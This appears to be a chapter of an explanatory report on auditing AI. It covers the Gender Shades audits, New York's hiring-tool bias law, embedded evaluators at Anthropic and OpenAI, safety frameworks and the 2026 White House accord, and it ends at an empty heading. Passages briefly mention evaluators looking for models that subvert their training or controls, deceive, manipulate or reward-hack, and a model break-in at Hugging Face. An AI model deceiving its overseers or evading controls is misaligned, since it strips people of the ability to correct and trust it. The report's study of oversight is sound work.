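Unlike the employer, a rejected job applicant can't rerun a hiring tool to check an explanation. To find out whether the tool treats people fairly, she needs someone who can test it or see its results for many applicants. An audit is a check of this kind, made against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run the system.

Audits differ mainly in who does them. In an internal audit, a separate team at the company checks its colleagues' work. The team can see almost everything and can raise a problem before release, but the company's managers decide whether to disclose it outside the company. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm, which usually sees only what the company shows it and may hope for more work from it. Researchers can also audit a product without the company's permission, for example by buying access as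 customers. They choose what to test and publish, but they cannot inspect the training data, and the company can change the product or close their accounts.

An audit does not fix problems by itself. The company also needs a reason to act on the findings, such as bad publicity, lost sales or a fine.

### Face-analysis companies that researchers named

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out the best-known successful audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), without permission from the companies whose software they tested. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classified faces as male or female. The products misclassified no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, depending on the product.

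In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
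| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first audit, still had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace for other reasons, Amazon and Kairos should have had lower error rates.

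The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose at random which companies to name. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so those two may also have improved, from an even worse start. With only five companies, the difference could also come from something unrelated to the audit, such as when each company had planned its next update. The follow-up used the same official portraits, so it does not show how much the new versions improved on blurred or badly lit pictures.

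Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean less harm, because a police force could use more accurate face software to track more people. Amazon disputed the follow-up, arguing that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a face. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests probably affected the timing more. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's sex.

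The case met most of the conditions that helped disclosure work in other industries, such as a simple measure and figures from an independent source. The problem was also unusually easy to fix, because engineers could reduce the errors by training on more varied faces.

### How New York City measures bias in hiring tools

New York City tried to make audits routine for automated hiring and promotion tools with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use these tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of this kind of commercial software.

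The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 168 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.70 (21 ÷ 30).

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a group's selection rate deserves a closer look for possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In this example, the tool would have to advance 192 women, 24 more than it did, to reach 0.80. A lower ratio does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in relevant experience, and a higher one does not prove fairness.

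New York's law does not require a tool to pass its audit, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool unchanged. The idea behind the law is that applicants will avoid employers with bad figures, so employers will want fairer tools. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a low published ratio could also help someone sue.

The law requires auditors to examine combinations of sex and ethnicity, which can reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the separate figures for each. The table shows a hypothetical example with 100 applicants in each combination.

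| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Selection rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 30 | 26 | 28% |
| Black applicants | 26 | 20 | 23% |
| Selection rate overall | 28% | 23% | |

The ratio is 0.82 for both women and Black applicants, which is above four-fifths. But the tool advances Black women at only 0.67 times the rate for white men.

The required audit does not cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 60 could have perfect ratios. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data (fewer than 36 of 1,800 applicants), because a few people either way would change the result. Employers may pool their data with other employers that use the same tool, so a wide gap at one employer can disappear in the average.

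The city's rules also mostly leave it to the auditor how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study. An audit can exclude data from certain periods if the report discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe their audit firm's attempt to automate these checks. They say other cities should consider, among other things, the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself before copying the law.

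### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find audit results. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice.

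The search cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no report on their websites were breaking the law. An employer without a posted report may not use such a tool at all, may have sent its notice by email, which is legal, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also never have heard of the law, or it may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one with no duty under it.

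The law's definition of a hiring tool makes this worse. Software counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the recruiters who took over were, and nobody has to audit them.

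Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with good results have more reason to publish. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and half have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 20 of the 50 good reports and one of the 50 bad ones, about 95% of the published reports will look good. There is some evidence that this happens. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

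Employers can save money by hiding a bad audit report. The fines are $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues, while a discrimination case can cost far more. A minimum standard would reduce the incentive to hide bad reports if employers had time to fix problems before anyone could sue, but it would also give them another threshold to aim for.

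The reports that the students did find were mostly tables with little explanation, and none gave an applicant enough information to decide whether to apply. Employers put them in website footers, in lists of frequently asked questions or among other legal notices. The study is limited because it took place only a few months after the law came into force and drew its sample largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so low-paid jobs may be different.

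### When the state audited the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law. An applicant can complain about a missing notice only if she knows that a tool assessed her, and the notice was supposed to tell her that. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the department when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy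 of its reviews.

The department accepted most of the 13 recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to prepare for stricter and more organised enforcement. If the department follows through, the Comptroller's audit will have fixed a problem in enforcement, but that alone would not fix a biased hiring tool. The state's auditors had an advantage over the people who audit hiring tools because the city department they audited neither chose nor paid them.

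Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Without a list of the employers that use these tools, researchers cannot work out what share of the tools are biased or whether that share is falling. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the law's design. A public register of every covered tool, including those that employers consider exempt, would solve much of the problem. Imposing a duty on vendors would too, because they have the data and can retrain the tools but have no obligation under the law.

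### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Auditors can count whom a hiring tool selects, but with the most capable general-purpose models, much of what matters happens inside the company, often before release. Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a model when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a problem that arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on company procedures that a tester cannot discover by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants access inside companies, but its examples are good.

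The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, and Anthropic compared these evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, who have desks and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's findings but can require redactions.

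A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. They will examine training, testing and the models' use inside OpenAI, and assess whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt.

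Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with what METR and Anthropic have disclosed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, with access described as employee-like | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety documents |
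| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over the report | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can say that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | Transluce can say what access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

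Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and can read the models' raw reasoning. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because Apollo's case for embedding is partly based on what models do before release. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings, so a warning could still reach people with authority over the company, though the public would not hear of it from Transluce. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

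In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry might well keep quiet.

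OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with voluntarily choosing capable evaluators but concludes that it has not kept its promise. That conclusion seems fair, because a six-week pilot is a sensible start but gives evaluators much less access than an employee has.

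### What evaluators have changed so far

These programmes are too new to have a record, but METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports before. During a 2025 review of a report on sabotage by AI models, both METR and Anthropic revised their documents several times. METR judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

A later review was harsher. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to be very informative about the overall risk. Anthropic's summary of the survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed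 up research dangerously before it could do all the work itself.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to update the public report in response. METR had found a counting error and a gap in the reasoning that Anthropic had missed or let through, and it got at least a promise of correction. But these corrections only change a document, and it would be stronger evidence for audits if an evaluator's findings led a developer to retrain a model, restrict its use or delay a release.

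As auditors have gained deeper access, companies have kept more of the evidence secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with four companies, which removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report said so. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

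METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR. A second expert would want to see it for that reason.

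A committee of British MPs asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused, saying the information was too commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about competitors is reasonable, and a leak might also help them move faster. But a government body with experience handling secret material could read the full report and say whether it reached the same conclusions.

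### Who pays, who sets the limits and who can publish

The most familiar threat to an auditor's independence is being paid by the company it audits. Employers pay for the audits that New York requires, even though the law bars auditors with a financial stake in the company. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may not want to alarm its customers.

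Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides desks and equipment. Taking no payment removes one incentive to soften criticism, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to do so.

Personal ties can compromise an auditor's independence as much as money can. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

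METR's criticism of the February report shows that it will contradict Anthropic in public on some things. The criticism is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release, because METR and Anthropic agreed about the level of risk. The point about authority is harder to answer, because bank supervisors can stay when a bank wants them to leave, whereas an AI evaluator without legal powers depends on the company's continued consent. METR once said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

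Few people have the skills for this work, and most of them come from the same small community as the developers. A rule against all social ties might leave only evaluators who don't understand the models. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would help with the problem of ties, because a second evaluator with different social ties could rerun them.

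Control over scope can distort an audit even when the auditor is honest. In New York, an employer decides whether its tool falls under the law, and OpenAI decides on every request for more access. Transluce's right to publish a list of refusals is a useful protection because it shows readers what the evaluator could not examine. If an auditor may report only results and not what was off limits, even an accurate report can give a false impression.

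The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite research on false data from third-party auditors, including a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013). Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

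The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. The factories also faced a regulator that had legal limits to enforce, and New York's hiring law sets no such limits. The city could still copy most of the arrangement by charging each employer a fee, assigning auditors by lottery and paying a second firm to recheck a sample of their work. For the most capable models, there are too few qualified evaluators for a lottery to make much difference, and a judgement about whether a model is deceptive is harder to recheck than a smoke reading. Developers could still pay into a common fund that someone else controls, which would at least stop a company from cutting off the money after a bad report.

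## Do AI companies keep their own safety promises?

Auditors need criteria to check a company against. New York's hiring law supplies a measure for hiring tools, but the criteria for the most capable models have mostly been promises that developers wrote or negotiated themselves. Sixteen companies made commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, about a dozen have published their own frontier safety frameworks, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026.

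A company can break a safety promise outright, word it so loosely that nobody could tell whether it was kept, or rewrite it before keeping it becomes a burden. There is much more evidence of loose wording and rewriting than of outright breaches, partly because a vague promise is hard to break.

### How a frontier safety framework works

The core of a framework is a promise that if a model becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing, the company will have a particular safeguard in place. The table splits this promise into five steps, using help with biological weapons as the example.

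| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name a danger | The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Nobody sets a threshold for a danger nobody thought of |
| Set a capability threshold | The model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training | People disagree about what "significantly" means |
| Test the model | Specialists check how much it helps novices with the difficult steps | Testers fail to bring out an ability the model has |
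| Require a safeguard | Filters on dangerous requests, and security against theft of the model | The company does not know how strong the safeguard has to be |
| Pause if the safeguard is missing | No release or further training until it is ready | Competitors carry on, and the company changes its mind |

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a company should also state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance a year that its model helps cause a mass-casualty attack, and it puts the chance at 2% without safeguards. The safeguards have to remove 95% of the risk (2% × 0.05 = 0.1%). If they remove only 80%, the remaining chance is 0.4% and the company should hold the model back. The 2% and the 80% would both be rough estimates, but everyone could see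 if the company later raised its limit to 0.5%.

Real thresholds are less clear-cut. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The worry is that models could improve faster than anyone can test and secure them. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear.

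Anthropic now responds to this kind of danger mostly through procedures. It publishes risk reports in which it argues that its safeguards are adequate, and it has committed to outside review of them. Whether it would pause depends partly on its competitors. METR's criticism in February 2026 concerned a report on this danger. In October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate doesn't establish whether any model has reached the threshold, although it sounds close, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and compared it with a more recent period.

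### The promises of 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) say the commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them. They therefore turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, using its own words where they could.

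| Commitment | Questions |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders test models for dangers | 3 |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| Help people recognise AI-made pictures and sound | 4 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 |
| Study risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 |
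| Use AI on major social problems and help the public understand it | 3 |

The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool. They gave a point when the company's own documents showed that it had done what the question asked. They ignored leaks and news reports.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero on that commitment.

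Companies could score 52% without having broken about half of their promises. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score badly. Several of the companies that scored zero for weight security do little model development, so that promise never suited them well.

Even a high score in the study doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. OpenAI would probably have tested its models and published safety research without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could report, six months after making a promise, what they had changed to keep it.

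In July 2023, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company building a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. In September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research non-profit SaferAI, instead examined how much companies promise in their frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

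They also calculated that an imaginary company copying the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

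The 54% figure is useful for answering the complaint that the standard is impossible, because at least one AI company had already put each practice behind it in writing. This does not show that a single company could manage all of them, or that the companies were carrying out the practices they had described.

The gap is widest and hardest to excuse for governance. Measuring the risk from a new kind of model may require science that does not exist yet, but companies can appoint a senior risk officer now. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

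Many of the promises also left companies free to decide what to do. Companies wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, often without naming who would decide. Some promised to develop safeguards later instead of describing them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the usual list of weapons and cyberattacks.

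These scores depend on the template, which SaferAI helped develop. A reader who thinks nuclear-style risk management is wrong for a young technology will not be alarmed by a score of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and they concede that scoring takes judgement. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that thinks it was treated unfairly can identify the specific score it disputes.

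### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas.

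| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including for the danger that people lose control of it. Even the best companies got a D+. The reviewers doubted that monitoring and interpretability would be enough, because finding a problem does not prevent it.

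Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no framework of their own. Among the five that had one, the reviewers were most worried about who could block a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. xAI had thresholds but no procedure connecting them to release decisions, so it could cross one without breaking any promise.

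Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute behind the index has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that members of its grading panel, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. The index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey. A company that keeps every promise it has made could still lose marks on both indicators.

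The effect on the overall grade is probably small, though. Both indicators belong to an area with ten indicators, and the six areas count equally. If reviewers gave each indicator the same weight, the pair would make up about 3% of the total (2/10 × 1/6), too little to explain an F. The confidentiality of individual grades is a greater problem, because readers cannot see how far the institute's seven reviewers disagreed.

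Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers choose the safety controls. This is a fair point about filters and monitoring, but a poor reason for having no safety framework. Meta published a framework while releasing models for anyone to download, and a developer that cannot withdraw a model once it is released arguably has a greater need for a risk threshold before release.

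Anthropic came first in both this index and SaferAI's study, but the two results are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the part on frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

According to Future of Life Institute reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. This finding is much less subjective than the reviewers' letter grades, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

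### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's policy is the best case to follow because the company announces its revisions and gives reasons for them.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause development and release |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use temporary measures that give the same level of assurance; if those fail, withdraw the model and apply tighter restrictions |
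| 3.0 (February 2026) | Consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original promise to stop if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for trying substitutes first when a safeguard was missing. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 version made that exception central to the policy.

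Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 would keep what had worked over two years, improve what had not, and make the company's decisions more open to scrutiny. Its main argument against a unilateral pause was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards by itself.

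The argument has some merit, because the total risk might have fallen only slightly if Anthropic had stopped and nobody else had. But the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it would apply when it was hard to keep. Every other developer can make the same argument. Suppose three developers would each prefer that all of them stop, but each will stop only if the other two do. Without a way to agree to stop and check that the others have, all three will carry on.

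One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but this is hard to prove. OpenAI had already said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly.

A conditional pledge could still be worth having if it specified which competitors count, what evidence would show that they had stopped, and who decides. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute notes that all of this depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical terms that others can verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger or end the pause.

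It is sensible for companies to have some flexibility to revise their safety frameworks, since a test written in 2023 may be useless for a 2026 model. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improves or weakens a framework. Scientific uncertainty also does not justify omitting from a framework who has the power to stop a release.

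In return for the weaker pledge, Anthropic made more commitments to publish and released a public list of safety goals with version 3.0. In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. By the company's own account it kept these promises, though they are much easier to keep than a promise to stop.

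### What companies did when a promise became costly

There is no systematic study of whether frontier developers follow their own frameworks. There are only individual cases, which point in different directions.

The best evidence that a company keeps its safety promises is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

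Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute. Even the limits that remain can be hard to apply, because a developer cannot be sure that a customer is respecting them without seeing how the customer uses its model. When reporters pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

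OpenAI told the institute that some external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Such tests can still protect the public, but they come too late to protect anyone from what a model does during internal use, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before that break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the company emails behind the report. In those emails, executives pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If the account is right, OpenAI's conduct fell well short of what its public statements implied. It is harder to determine whether the company broke a specific written commitment.

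Public grading may put some pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and has an obvious interest in the survey's success, told Axios that it was already influencing discussions inside companies. He said more than half now take part, although almost none were interested at first. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

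### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, with the Hugging Face incident still in the news, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later lists of signatories show SpaceX instead of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing".

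The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give internal oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review each company's progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord had no dates at first. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

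| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring basic internal standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check whether it has kept to the accord |

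Some of the commitments are firmer than others. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by a fixed date but, as Stan points out, set no date for the auditor to finish. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". That wording fits the July break-in well, but it fits other dangers less well, such as a model that helps a customer plan an attack.

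The accord differs from the 2023 commitments in several other respects.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, including Amazon and Microsoft | 6 companies, five of which also signed in 2023 |
| Subjects | Testing, security, labelling, bias, privacy, public education and more | Mainly keeping control of models |
| Deadlines | None for particular steps | December 2026 and January 2027 |
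| Who checks | Nobody | An outside auditor and a board committee |
| What the public gets | Reports on abilities, limits and risks | A plan for safety controls |
| Penalty for failure | None | None |

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, fit the companies that make them, and allow the public to check the results. The 2026 accord is more specific, since anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. But the companies set their own minimum standards, so a company could meet the deadline with a low one. The accord also applies the same terms to Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as to OpenAI.

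It does worst on public checking because the deadlines do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or the board committee's conclusions. The auditor could find a company's controls inadequate, the committee could agree, and the company could still release its next model without anyone outside knowing about the finding.

The accord's effect will vary by company. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working inside them when they agreed to the dates, so hiring an auditor may change little for them. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no auditing mechanism for Meta's framework. If SpaceX has a working safety team in January, with named people and the authority to delay a release, the accord will have brought about a change that years of published frameworks had not.

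## What changes when safety promises become law?

A company that breaks the White House accord faces no penalty. Since January 2026, however, California has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and can fine them if they don't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### How California's law works

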